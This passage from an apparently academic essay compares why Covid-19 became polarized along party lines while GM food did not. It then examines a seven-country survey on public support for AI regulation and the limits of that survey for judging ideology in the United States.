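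That study was partly a test of why conservatives doubt climate science. If they doubted it only because they dislike regulation, they should have welcomed GM food as a business opportunity, but they didn't. A party's general view of regulation is therefore not enough to divide voters over a new technology.

The parties do differ a little on GM food. McFadden (2016), in *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food*, found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree both that GM food is safe and that humans cause global warming. But GM food has not become a subject of party politics.

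Two of the drivers were clearly present. A few seed and chemical companies had a lot to lose, and opponents spent more than $40 million to defeat a 2012 California ballot measure that would have required labels on GM food. Many critics of GM food also attacked one of those companies, Monsanto, in populist terms. But party leaders gave no clear cues. Congress passed a national labeling law in 2016 with votes from both parties, and Obama signed it. Partisan media had little to disagree about, and neither party was closely identified with the issue.

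| | Covid-19 | GM food |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing party cues | Strong | Weak |
| Partisan media | Strong | Weak |
| Concentrated industry stakes | Weak | Strong |
| Populist framing | Mostly after the split began | Strong |
| Issue ownership | Weak at first | Weak |
| Result | A clear gap within weeks | Little or no gap after 20 years |

This comparison supports party cues and partisan media as explanations, and suggests that industry stakes and populist anger don't divide the parties by themselves. It also shows a limit of the White House effect. In 2016, after nearly eight years of a Democratic president, Republicans were no more worried about GM food than Democrats were. Voters probably have to connect an issue with the president before a change of president can affect their views on it.

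Two cases can't prove much, and these two also differ in other ways. Covid-19 disrupted everyone's life, while most people could ignore GM food. Hans Noel's theory that parties fight over whatever voters care about would explain both results without any of the drivers. AI in 2026 lies somewhere between the two. Many people dislike the few powerful companies behind it, as with GM food, and the president plays down the danger, as with Covid-19.

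### Opinion on AI in other countries

*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Average support ranged from 4.8 in India to 5.6 in China, with the United States at 5.4. Support was higher among people who were older, better educated or saw AI as a risk. Left-right ideology made no significant difference.

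In a second part of the survey, respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or companies would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. People were 12 points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety. The left and the right made similar choices. Lundgren and Tallberg had predicted that the left would favor government rules more than the right would, but found only a modest difference.

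Based on the drivers, we would expect little partisan sorting in most of these countries. Most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so other countries' industries have less at stake. Battiston and colleagues, whose experiment included Germany, described AI as an issue that parties had not yet campaigned on. China has no competing parties, so its citizens can't sort by party. Canada was not in the survey, but Borwein and colleagues found that fear for jobs was associated with the left there and with the right in the United States. This suggests that the direction of any split depends on each country's parties, not on the technology.

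But the survey can't show that ideology is unimportant in the United States, where several of the drivers were present by December 2025. Only 2,012 of the respondents were American, about 14% of the total, and the main results on ideology combine all seven countries. Suppose that Americans on the left scored half a point higher on support for regulation than Americans on the right, and that ideology made no difference anywhere else. The combined difference would be only about

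0.5 × 0.14 = 0.07 points,

which would be very hard to distinguish from zero.

Lundgren and Tallberg also measured ideology instead of party, using three questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibility for people's welfare. Their measure is a poor substitute for party in the United States if Kyle Saunders is right that social and cultural views now divide the parties more than economics does. A Trump voter who wants higher taxes on the rich would count as left-wing.

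Publishing the results on ideology for the American respondents alone could answer part of this objection. Other countries could also provide a better test of the White House effect than the United States. If a country's government changed hands while its parties still agreed about AI, any change in how much their voters worried about it would be hard to attribute to party cues.
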